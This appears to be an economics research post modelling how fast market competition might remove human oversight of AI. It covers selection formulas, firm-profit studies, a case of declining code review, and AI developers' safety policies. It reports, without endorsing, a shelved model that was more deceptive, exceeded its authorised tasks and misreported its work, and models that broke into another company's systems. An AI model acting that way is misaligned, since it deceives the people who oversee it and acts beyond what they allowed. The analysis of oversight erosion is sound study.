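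Lagging firms are probably held back more by the changes they must make to use a new tool than by getting hold of it. The OECD's *The best versus the rest*, a version of the study by Andrews and colleagues, suggests that new technologies require increasingly sophisticated investments alongside them, and that much of the know-how is tacit, so people learn it by doing and can't easily write it down. A firm may have to clean up its records, retrain staff and redesign jobs before a rented AI model saves it much money. AI could make some of this cheaper, for example by writing code. But in Bessen and Wang's data, cheaper software did not lead more firms to invest in their own.

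### Which of the two limits the removal of reviewers?

Suppose two insurers rent the same model to decide 10,000 claims a month. The model gets 200 of them wrong, and each mistake costs the insurer $500. A person can check a claim for $4 and, we assume for simplicity, always catches a mistake. Checking every claim therefore costs $40,000 a month and prevents $100,000 in losses.

The first insurer has years of well-organised records and can pick out the 500 riskiest claims, which contain 180 of the 200 mistakes. Checking them costs $2,000 and the missed mistakes cost $10,000, for a total of $12,000. The second insurer can't tell which claims are risky. If it checked 500 at random, it would catch about ten mistakes and its total cost would be $97,000, so it keeps reviewing every claim. Both insurers have the same tool, but the first can review a twentieth as many claims only because it can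 reorganise its work around the tool.

A better model could let the second insurer save money by dropping review altogether, without better records or redesigned jobs. If mistakes fall from 200 to 60 a month, checking nothing costs $30,000, while checking everything costs $40,000. Dropping review saves money whenever there are fewer than 80 mistakes a month, and both insurers can rent the improved model on the day it comes out.

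While mistakes are frequent and expensive, methods with fewer reviewers can spread only as fast as firms are able to reorganise, which would probably take years, as with other complex methods. Once models are reliable enough that unreviewed work is cheaper, access matters more than the ability to reorganise, and the delay could shrink to months at firms that already use AI. This shift depends on what mistakes cost the firm itself, so a firm may stop reviewing while mistakes are still common if customers or the public bear most of the cost.

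Suppliers could also speed up the first case by selling the reorganisation along with the tool. Amazon did something similar when it turned its internal computing systems into a service that any firm can rent, and Bessen cites research showing that such cloud services help productive start-ups grow. A supplier that had studied many insurers' claims could learn which ones need a human check and sell that knowledge to an insurer with poor records.

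## How fast would selection alone remove a costly practice?

Insurers change their practices when they rent a better model or buy a better way of choosing claims to review. Selection can remove a costly practice even if no firm changes what it does, because firms without the practice grow faster than firms with it. How long this takes depends on how much the practice costs and how strongly profit affects growth.

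### From a profit gap to a number of years

Suppose an industry has two types of firm. Payers inspect every item by hand and non-payers don't, which leaves the payers' profit rate lower by a gap of Δ. For each extra point of profit, a firm's sales grow by an extra β points a year. This β is the *k* of the replicator equation, renamed because researchers usually estimate it as a regression coefficient. The odds, meaning the payers' market share divided by the non-payers' share, then shrink at a constant rate of βΔ a year:

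$$\frac{x_t}{1-x_t} = \frac{x_0}{1-x_0}\,e^{-\beta\Delta t}$$

Here *x* is the payers' share and *t* is the number of years. At a share of 90 per cent, the odds are 9 to 1. At 10 per cent, they are 1 to 9, which is 81 times lower. The time between the two is therefore

$$t = \frac{\ln 81}{\beta\Delta} \approx \frac{4.39}{\beta\Delta}$$

with Δ written as a fraction, so that 2 points is 0.02. These are illustrative results:

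| Profit gap (Δ) | Years if β = 1 | Years if β = 0.5 | Years if β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 439 | 879 | 2,197 |
| 2 points | 220 | 439 | 1,099 |
| 5 points | 88 | 176 | 439 |
| 10 points | 44 | 88 | 220 |
| 20 points | 22 | 44 | 110 |

If profit means return on assets, β is about 1 for firms that reinvest all their profit and don't borrow. With a gap of 2 points, the payers' share would then take about 220 years to fall from 90 to 10 per cent, and would still be 88 per cent after ten years. If the payers earn 8 per cent and the non-payers earn 10, the payers' sales double about every nine years even as their share declines.

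The gap in return on assets also depends on a firm's sales per dollar of assets. An inspection cost of 2 per cent of sales lowers the return by 1.2 percentage points at a manufacturer with $100 million of assets and $60 million of yearly sales, but by 6 points at a shop whose yearly sales are three times its assets. With β = 1, the times are about 366 years for the manufacturer's gap and 73 years for the shop's.

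All these numbers rest on strong assumptions, some of which may not hold for human oversight of AI:

- No firm starts or stops inspecting.
- No new firms enter, or those that do have the same mix of practices as the existing ones.
- The profit gap stays the same.
- Payers and non-payers charge the same price, so inspection affects growth only through profit.
- The two types are otherwise alike on average, and β is the same for both.
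- Firms that lose money shrink gradually and don't go bankrupt.
- There are enough firms for good and bad luck to average out.

The bankruptcy assumption makes the bottom row of the table especially doubtful. If non-payers earn 10 per cent and the gap is 20 points, payers lose a tenth of their assets every year. Most would probably run out of money long before 22 years had passed.

### How strongly does profit affect growth?

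*Corporate performances and market selection*, by Bottazzi, Dosi and colleagues, estimates β for Italian and French manufacturers with at least 20 employees, using data from about 1990 to 2004. It measures profit as a share of sales, before depreciation, and compares each firm with itself over time. In the median Italian industry, a firm's sales grew about 0.7 percentage points faster in a year when its profit margin was one percentage point higher. In France, the figure was about 0.8.

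These estimates are probably too high, because a rush of orders raises a firm's sales and its profit margin together even if profit has no effect on growth. When Bottazzi and colleagues averaged the data over periods of four or five years, the median β fell to about 0.3 in Italy and 0.45 in France. Twelve of the 74 industry estimates were negative. At these medians, if inspection cost 2 per cent of sales, the payers' share would take about 700 years in Italy and 490 in France to fall from 90 to 10 per cent.

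Even these values may not apply to a lasting cost. A firm that has always inspected by hand differs in this way from its rivals, but a method that compares each firm only with its own past leaves out such lasting differences. Bottazzi and colleagues also compared firms with one another in a single year and found that growth barely rose with profit. If β is zero for lasting differences in profit, selection through growth never removes the practice.

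*Testing the Principle of "Growth of the Fitter"* tests whether past profits predict later growth, which avoids some of the problem with same-year data. Alex Coad followed 9,721 French manufacturers from 1996 to 2002. Higher past profits led to faster growth in sales and employment but slower growth in value added (sales minus the cost of materials and other bought inputs). His *Disentangling the firm growth process* found that growth in profits was not followed by much growth in employment.

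Other studies disagree about whether β is positive. Dosi, Pugliese and Santoleri (2017), in *Growth and survival of the 'fitter'?*, list 13 studies that relate profitability to growth. Four found a positive effect, six found no clear effect and one found a negative effect, while two reported only how much of the variation in growth profitability explains. Their own data cover American firms from their founding in 2004 until 2011. Profitability played a negligible part in these firms' growth and had no significant effect on their survival.

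Productivity predicts growth better than profit does, but mainly in the year it changes. Dosi, Moschella and colleagues (2015) studied about 36,000 manufacturers in France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States in *Productivity, market selection and corporate growth*. In the typical industry, a firm whose productivity rose by 10 per cent had about 2 points more sales growth that year, but staying at the higher level brought no further boost. By this estimate, a practice that lowered productivity by 10 per cent would reduce a firm's sales by about 2 per cent in the first year, and its market share would then stop falling. But the same-year effect could again come from busy periods, when workers produce more because there are more orders.

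Profit and productivity explain little of the variation in firms' growth. Bottazzi and colleagues put profitability's share at about 5 per cent. A low share doesn't by itself make selection slow, although researchers often call selection weak because of it. Suppose each point of profit adds exactly one point of growth, but luck typically moves a firm's growth by 20 points in either direction. Profit then explains very little of any one firm's growth, but across thousands of firms the luck averages out, and those paying for the costly practice lose market share as fast as the formula predicts. For this forecast, the low and uncertain values of β are much better evidence of slow selection than the low explained share.

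Luck matters more in an industry with few firms. Growth rates within an industry have a standard deviation of about 20 per cent in France and 40 per cent in the United Kingdom, according to Dosi, Moschella and colleagues. Suppose an industry has ten firms of equal size, five that pay for inspection and five that don't, with growth rates that vary as much as in France, a profit gap of 2 points and β = 1. If luck is independent from firm to firm and year to year, it will typically move the odds more than selection does for about the first 40 years. The firms that pay for inspection could easily gain market share for decades despite the expense.

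### A small cost among large differences

A cost of 1 point is also small compared with the differences in profit between firms. Among the 498 surviving American companies in the study by Mundt and colleagues, the median return on assets was about 9.5 per cent, and returns differed from it by about 5.8 points on average. The returns roughly followed a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and thicker tails than a normal distribution. An extra cost of 1 point would therefore move a company from the median to about the 42nd percentile. If companies with and without the cost differed only by that cost and by chance, a randomly chosen company with the cost would still earn a higher return than a randomly chosen company without it about 46 per cent of the time.

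If half the firms paid the 1-point cost, the cost would account for only about 0.4 per cent of the variance in returns. This doesn't slow selection in the formula, which depends on the average gap between firms that pay and firms that don't. But other differences between the two groups could easily outweigh the cost. Suppose the firms that inspect by hand are also better managed, which adds 3 points to their profits, while inspection takes away 2. They then earn 1 point more than the firms that don't inspect by hand, and inspection spreads even though each firm doing it would earn more without it.

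*The reason why profitable firms do not necessarily grow* (Holm, Andersen and Metcalfe, 2014) borrows a method from evolutionary biology to separate such effects. The selection gradient is the effect of one trait on relative growth with the other measured traits held constant. In the inspection example, the gradient for inspection is negative even though inspecting firms gain market share. βΔ should represent this gradient, but estimating it requires data on every trait that matters.

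Holm and colleagues also explain why higher profits may not lead to faster growth. Firms differ in how much they want to expand, and a growing firm may have to offer higher wages to attract workers. Suppose payers earn 8 per cent and reinvest 60 per cent of their profit, while non-payers earn 10 per cent and reinvest 40 per cent. The payers grow by 4.8 per cent a year and the non-payers by 4, so the less profitable type gains market share. Owners who care more about the firm's future than about dividends might both pay for inspection and reinvest more.

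### Why λ is not a selection rate

With β = 1 and a gap of 2 points, selection takes 220 years to reduce the payers' share from 90 to 10 per cent. The persistence coefficient, λ, does not measure how fast selection works, and substituting a λ of 0.5 for βΔ in the formula would wrongly give about nine years.

λ describes how fast a firm's profit returns to its own long-run level, p̂, after a good or bad year. A permanent inspection cost lowers p̂ but need not affect λ. Suppose a firm that pays for inspection normally earns 2 points less than firms that don't, then has a lucky year in which it earns 2 points more. With λ = 0.5, it is level with them a year later, 1 point behind after two years, and close to 2 points behind again a few years after that. With λ = 0.9, the return takes much longer, but the lasting gap is still 2 points, so selection against inspection takes equally long.

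λ cannot replace β either, because it relates a firm's profit to its earlier profit, whereas β relates profit to growth. Every firm in an industry could keep exactly the same market share for ever while its profits rose and fell with a λ of 0.5. In that industry β would be zero, so selection would never remove anything.

A high λ can even speed up selection, because a firm whose profit falls temporarily recovers more slowly and so has more years of below-average growth. The slow fading of abnormal profits is therefore not evidence that selection is slow.

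Profit rates can also converge without firms' methods converging. *The Invisible Hand as an Emergent Property* (Fabbri, Fiaschi and Ricci, 2026) presents a model in which firms move to more profitable industries until profit rates are equal everywhere. No firm has to close or be replaced by a more efficient rival. The paper's data on more than 750,000 firms in 14 EU countries fit this account. Between 2018 and 2023, average returns on shareholders' equity in 680 industries moved closer together, while average output per worker did not. To measure selection against inspection, researchers would need to know which firms inspect and track their combined market share.

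### What happens if the assumptions change?

The table drops one assumption at a time. Every row starts with a profit gap of 2 points and shows how many years the payers' share takes to fall from 90 to 10 per cent.

| Change to the model | Years if β = 1 | Years if β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 220 | 1,099 |
| Entrants without the practice take 2% of the market a year | 69 | 98 |
| Entrants without the practice take 8% of the market a year | 24 | 27 |
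| Payers sometimes copy non-payers | 37 | 42 |
| The gap grows by 1 point a year | 28 | 64 |
| Buyers choose the cheaper firm whenever a contract ends | 6 | 6 |

In most of these cases, β matters much less than in the original formula. If entrants take 2 per cent of the market a year, reducing β to a fifth of its value adds only about 30 years, because entry removes the practice even if profit has no effect on growth.

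The entry rates of 2 and 8 per cent a year are rough conversions of the five-year figures that Glen and colleagues cite, the lower for the United States and the higher for South Korea and Taiwan. The calculation assumes that no entrant inspects by hand and that entrants take sales from the two existing types of firm in proportion to each type's size. Entrants have some reason to choose the cheaper method, since they have no inspection department to dismantle. But if hand inspection is as common among entrants as among existing firms, entry does not change the forecast.

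In the table, each payer compares itself with one randomly chosen rival a year and, if the rival doesn't inspect, has a one in ten chance of imitating it. This adds 0.10 to βΔ, which was 0.02, so imitation causes most of the decline in inspection. Raising the chance to one in two cuts the time from 37 years to about eight.

Changes inside firms seem to matter more than shifts in market share. In the four countries that Dosi, Moschella and colleagues studied, movement of workers between existing firms accounted for between −1 and 10 per cent of productivity growth in the median industry, and changes within firms accounted for the rest. Those changes include firms' own inventions as well as imitation, so we can't use them to estimate how fast firms copy one another. The Indian textile firms hardly copied one another in nine years, but copying would have required them to learn new methods. A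 firm that already knows what its inspectors cost can dismiss them without learning much, so practices that save money by doing less may spread faster.

*A growing gap.* If non-payers keep finding ways to save money that payers can't use, the gap widens. When it starts at Δ₀ and grows by *g* a year, the payers' share reaches 10 per cent when

$$\beta\left(\Delta_0 t + \tfrac{1}{2} g t^2\right) = \ln 81$$

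If the gap starts at 2 points and grows by 1 point a year, with β = 1, this takes about 28 years, by which time the gap is 30 points. But payers that began with a return of 8 per cent would be making losses after eight years if the non-payers stayed at 10 per cent. Unless their owners kept adding money, many would close well before the 28 years were up. A practice can therefore look safe for several years and then disappear quickly, which a forecast based on today's gap would miss.

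*Price competition.* The original formula assumes that both types charge the same price, so payers lose profit but not customers. If payers add the cost of inspection to their prices, buyers may leave. Suppose 30 per cent of contracts end each year, and every buyer whose contract ends chooses the cheaper firm. The payers' share then falls from 90 to 10 per cent in about six years. The size of the price difference doesn't matter as long as buyers notice it and see the products as identical. The non-payers must also expand fast enough to serve everyone who switches, which may be difficult if they need new factories.

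A firm that pays for inspection can avoid this by matching its rivals' price and accepting a lower profit. It then keeps its customers, and the lower profit again affects only its growth. It can continue as long as its profit before inspection covers the cost of inspecting and its owners are willing.

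## Does slow profit convergence protect human oversight of AI?

Owners who accept a lower profit can keep paying for human review of AI after their rivals drop it. Writers who expect competition to remove oversight think that few owners will do this, or that those who do will see their firms shrink. Evidence that abnormal profits can last for decades suggests that oversight could last longer than these writers expect.

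### The prediction

Hendrycks describes how oversight might end at an ordinary company. At first, people check the AI's work carefully. After months or years in which they find nothing to correct, the company drops the checks to save money. It then gives the AI broader tasks. If the AI has written good advertisements from detailed instructions for a year, the company may ask it to plan the next campaign. Companies that resist these changes lose out to their competitors. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) restates the argument.

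Hendrycks expects evolution among AI systems to be fast because many generations could pass within one human lifetime. This reasoning applies more to AI models than to the companies that use them. An insurer might replace its model every six months and still be in business a century later, so fast turnover of models does not imply fast selection among insurers.

*Gradual Disempowerment* gives reasons to expect the pressure on companies to grow. Investors will probably prefer a company that can expand by running more copies of an AI system to one that must hire and train people. Minimum wages, safety rules and payroll taxes make employees more expensive, while few such rules apply to AI. Companies that expect to automate a task have less reason to train people in it, so fewer people would be able to check the AI's work. Eventually, AI may work too fast and on too large a scale for people to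 oversee it, even if a company is willing to pay for oversight.

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Andrew Critch tells stories in which AI leads to human extinction even though no single person or machine causes it. In these stories, competitive pressure to produce drives events no matter who is in charge, so replacing one careless manager would change little.

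One reply to Critch is that competition does not favour disobedient AI. A company whose systems reliably do what its owners want can automate as fully as its rivals and produce as cheaply. Critch's prediction therefore depends on whether reliability costs extra, as it does when people have to check the work. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises a different assumption, that AI will keep improving. If progress stalled, people might remain better than AI at some checks, and companies would have more reason to keep people doing them.

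None of these works estimates how many years the removal of oversight would take.

### The counter-argument from profit persistence

The research on profits suggests an argument that it would take a long time:

1. Many firms earn more than the norm for years, so they can pay for oversight and still earn a normal profit.
2. Many firms that earn less than the norm also stay in business for years, so even firms that can't easily afford oversight may survive.
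3. Cheaper methods spread slowly from the best firms to the rest.
4. Competition will therefore remove oversight slowly.

The first two premises are well supported for large, established firms, and the third is well supported for methods that are hard to learn. But the conclusion follows only if firms keep oversight until competition forces them to drop it, the cost of oversight stays roughly the same, and AI companies resemble the manufacturers in most of the data.

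Profit data could also look the same whether oversight survived or vanished. Suppose ten insurers each earn 8 per cent on their assets after spending 2 per cent of those assets a year on human review. All ten drop review in the same year. Their returns rise to 10 per cent, and then competition lowers prices until they earn 8 per cent again. Because researchers measure each firm against the average, every insurer's abnormal profit is zero throughout, and λ and p̂ stay the same even though human review has ended.

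For the same reason, a firm can lose its above-normal profits without becoming less efficient. Suppose an eleventh insurer pays for review and earns 10 per cent, 2 points above the norm. If its rivals drop review and cut their prices by the amount they save, it has to match their prices to keep its customers, and it then earns only 8 per cent. A firm's past profits show only how much oversight it could afford while its rivals were paying for oversight too.

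### Cutting oversight without being forced

High profits let a firm pay for oversight but give its managers no reason to. If dismissing reviewers saves $1 million, a firm earning 12 per cent gains as much from doing so as a firm earning 8 per cent.

Firms that face little competition let some costs rise, as the Great Lakes iron ore mines did. But the extra staff at the mines were employees with their own jobs to defend, whereas human review of AI often protects customers or the public, who have no say in the firm's budget. Abnormal profits are therefore likely to protect oversight only where an owner, a manager or a well-organised group of employees wants to keep it.

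A weak firm may also survive because it cuts oversight. A company in trouble can dismiss reviewers within weeks, but it may need years to get out of a lease or pay off a debt. Any harm from unreviewed work might not appear until much later. So the long survival of unprofitable firms is poor evidence that they keep their expensive practices.

Slow imitation also offers little protection, because a firm can stop checking an AI's work without learning anything new, whereas Indian textile firms had to learn quality control before they could copy it. In the earlier illustration, even a modest rate of copying shortened the decline of a costly practice from 220 years to 37.

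### When checking costs more than doing

Suppose a programmer takes four hours to write a code change and a colleague takes one hour to review it. Review adds 25 per cent to the labour needed. If AI cuts the writing time to half an hour and review still takes an hour, a firm that reviews its code needs 1.5 hours per change and a firm that doesn't needs half an hour. The firm that reviews its code now needs three times as much labour per change as its rival, although both are far more productive than before.

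Reviewing AI-written code may also take more work than reviewing a colleague's. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8 per cent more rounds of review when AI had written the code. The paper also cites research at Google, where edits generated by machine learning dealt with 7.5 per cent of reviewers' comments. AI can therefore do some of the work that review creates, though in that case it did only a small part.

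The firm in the example could keep some oversight by reviewing one change in four. It would need 45 minutes of labour per change, only 50% more than its rival. Many firms may make a similar compromise, so oversight could shrink greatly without disappearing.

The cost of oversight also matters more in some industries than in others. If software is a small part of a firm's costs, tripling the labour spent on each change may hardly affect its profits. But human review could become one of the largest remaining costs in a firm where AI does most of the work, and estimates of how long firms have survived with costs a few per cent too high would then be of little use.

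### Companies that depend on investors

Most research on profit persistence covers firms that fund much of their growth from profits, but leading AI developers rely heavily on investors. OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion in November 2026, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published a prospectus in October 2026 before selling shares to the public. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that the company had lost money every year since its founding in 2021, and that it lost $80.7 billion on revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes that loss to an accounting rule that required Anthropic, as it became more valuable, to record a higher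 value for notes it had issued to investors. By his account, it took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in those six months and had $131 billion on hand. A study based on recorded profits would class Anthropic as extremely unprofitable when it could easily have paid for more human reviewers.

At such a company, growth depends on investors' expectations as well as earnings. Investors who think oversight prevents disasters can fund it through years of losses, while those who think it slows the company down can withhold their money before any profit gap appears in the accounts. The prospectus gives grounds for both views. It warns that precautions may make Anthropic's models improve more slowly than those of less careful rivals (Yeni Şafak, *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*), and that failing to manage safety risks could damage the company's brand and results (NDTV Profit, *Anthropic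 S-1 Confronts Doomsday*).

Anthropic can't spend all of its cash on oversight. Yeni Şafak reports that the company has promised to pay at least $417 billion for chips and servers, equal to nearly 13 years of its revenue at the early 2026 rate. Prices for processing text with AI have fallen by 97 per cent since the end of 2024, and none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google has stayed ahead of the others for long. The decades-long advantages of American manufacturers are therefore a poor guide to how long an AI developer's financial cushion will last.

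### When oversight pays for itself

Some oversight prevents losses larger than its cost, so a firm that seeks only profit should keep it, but managers may not notice that it is profitable. Suppose human review costs 1 per cent of a firm's assets each year, and without it the firm has a 5 per cent chance each year of an accident that costs 40 per cent of its assets. Review then prevents an average loss of 2 per cent a year, twice what it costs. Yet after five years, about 77 per cent of the firms without review have had no accident and have earned 1 percentage point more every year than firms that pay for it. A manager who compares the firm with one of these rivals will probably conclude that review wastes money. Hendrycks's scenario, in which companies drop checks after a long period without corrections, could therefore happen even where the checks are profitable.

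Customers may pay extra for reviewed work, and if they do, review need not lower profits. This works best when customers can tell whether the review took place. A patient knows whether a doctor has discussed a diagnosis with her, but a software buyer can't easily see whether anyone read the code.

A law that requires every competitor to have humans oversee its AI would remove the cost difference between careful and careless firms. They could then all raise prices to cover the cost of oversight. The law would work less well if some competitors were abroad and outside its reach, or if firms could comply by having an employee click "approve" without reading anything. *Gradual Disempowerment* also predicts that AI will develop faster than regulators can adapt.

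### A software company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. The company let its engineers use AI tools without a spending limit. In June 2025, its chief technology officer asked them to double, within a year, the number of pull requests they completed each month. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague usually reviews before it takes effect.

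Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Human review became rarer and less thorough:

| Share of pull requests with | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | About 39% | About 21% |
| Human approval without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| Automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

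The total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early level, while the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times. The company's staff reviewed more pull requests in total but a smaller share of them. If the shares in the table cover the same period, the number that people reviewed grew to about 2.4 times its early level, and the number that nobody reviewed grew ninefold.

The share of changes that developers later undid did not rise, so quality did not suddenly collapse. But He and colleagues point out that this measure misses security incidents and code that is hard to maintain. AI reviewers may also have caught many mistakes that people would have found.

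This happened without any careful firm losing its customers to a careless one. In the selection formula, with a profit gap of 2 points and β = 1, a practice would take about 67 years to fall from 89 to 68 per cent of a market. Human review fell that far inside one company in at most 28 months. Automated review also overtook human review within months of the announcement, but the company did not reach its productivity target until the tenth month, so learning to use the tools well took longer than reducing human review.

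The case can't show that competition caused the decline in review, because He and colleagues do not compare the company with its rivals or relate its review practices to its profits. They also regard the company as an unusually favourable setting for AI, so review may fall more slowly elsewhere. The chief technology officer had asked for more output, not less review, and review declined because people could not keep up.

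A shortage of reviewers' time can have this effect even where profit matters little. *On Autopilot?* (2026) studied open-source projects, where many contributors are volunteers. Most AI-assisted pull requests closed without an explicit review. Contributors who did not own the code they were changing got their AI-assisted work approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

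Until February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to stop training a model that reached a certain level of ability unless it could be certain the model would be safe. Anthropic then replaced this pledge with more flexible responses. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead." City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI* reports that, under the new policy, Anthropic would not halt work on a potentially dangerous model if a competitor had already released a similar one.

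This is the clearest 2026 case of people at a company giving competition as their reason for weakening a safety commitment. Competition affected Anthropic's policy without the company first having to fail, or even lose customers, because its managers acted on what they expected rivals to do.

Still, the stated reason may not be the only one. CP24's *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise* (2026) notes that the change came in the same week as a major dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. The pledge also concerned a pause that might become necessary, so dropping it did not in itself remove anyone already checking the company's models.

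Anthropic's earlier promise was also weaker than it sounded. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post written in a personal capacity to defend the change, says that the company had always reserved the right to revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The policy's July 2026 version still has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. A company that promises to be careful only if its rivals are can drop the promise as soon as they refuse, however large its profit cushion.

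One company's retreat may also encourage others. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI welcomes the new public risk reports but worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Those developers would be copying Anthropic with no profit gap to observe.

Pressure from outside shareholders is probably not the whole explanation. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as leaving the founders largely in control through a special share. He also concludes that the company will accept outside evaluators whether or not its competitors do, but will slow its development only if the rest of the industry does. If he is right, even founders who can overrule other shareholders may be unwilling to bear the cost of slowing down alone.

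### OpenAI's shelved model

In September 2026, by contrast, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after internal tests. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without asking. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that safety always involves a trade-off and that this model had not met the bar. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* calls it a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds.

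The decision shows that a company can delay an important product for safety reasons while competing fiercely. It is weaker evidence that a company will accept a lasting disadvantage. A model that exceeds its instructions and misreports what it has done is a worse product, so a company that cared only about profit might have shelved it too. OpenAI was also under close scrutiny because its models had broken into another company's systems that summer. Another incident could have driven away customers or led to stricter laws.

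The delay was also short, and it evidently did not leave OpenAI far behind. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, nearly two months after scrapping the earlier version, according to Bloomberg. It had also briefly paused training of its most capable systems, and resumed after cutting off the models' internet access. Bloomberg also reports OpenAI's claim that the new model beat Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a test of professional work, at a fraction of the cost.

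Longer or repeated delays would be harder to bear. Yeni Şafak reports that more than 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the quarter before its prospectus came from models less than six months old. If OpenAI's sales depend as heavily on new models, a company that took two extra months over every release could lose much of its market. A two-month delay could also halve the best closed models' four-month lead over open ones.

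Safety checks may also come under pressure even if no one decides to shorten them. Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus that new models could arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

### Data that would test the prediction

To test the prediction directly, researchers would need to know how much human oversight each firm in an industry uses, year by year. They would need the share of AI decisions that a person approved, the time people spent on each review, how often they changed the outcome, and what the reviews cost. The approval share alone isn't enough, because people approved half of the pull requests at He and colleagues' company without comment. Researchers could then link these figures to each firm's profits, prices, market share, funding and eventual closure or sale.

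With such data, they could separate changes inside firms from selection between them. Let *r* be the share of a firm's AI work that people review and *s* its market share. Average review in the industry is the sum of *s* × *r* across firms. For firms present in both years, it changes by

$$\Delta R = \sum \bar{s}\,\Delta r + \sum \bar{r}\,\Delta s$$

where a bar marks the average of the two years. The first sum measures changes inside firms and the second measures movement of market share between them.

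Suppose firm A reviews 90 per cent of its AI work and firm B reviews 30 per cent, and each has half the market. Later, A reviews 70 per cent and has 45 per cent of the market, while B still reviews 30 per cent and has the other 55. The average review rate, weighted by market share, has fallen from 60 to 48 per cent. A's decision to review less accounts for 9.5 points of that fall, and its loss of market share accounts for the other 2.5. A full study would also count firms that enter or leave the market.

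The calculation does not show why A reviewed less. To find out, researchers could compare markets that a cheaper, less careful rival entered with similar markets it did not enter. If competition removes oversight, review should fall more at established firms in the markets the rival entered. Researchers could also compare firms that had high profits before adopting AI with firms that had low profits. If high profits protect oversight, review should fall more slowly at the more profitable firms.

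Software is probably the easiest place to start, because its development tools already record who reviewed each change and what they wrote. He and colleagues built their measures of review from such records at one company and call for studies across several. With these records and financial accounts from a hundred companies, researchers could test whether more profitable firms keep more human review. They would also need data on accidents and security failures to tell whether the checks that firms dropped were needed.
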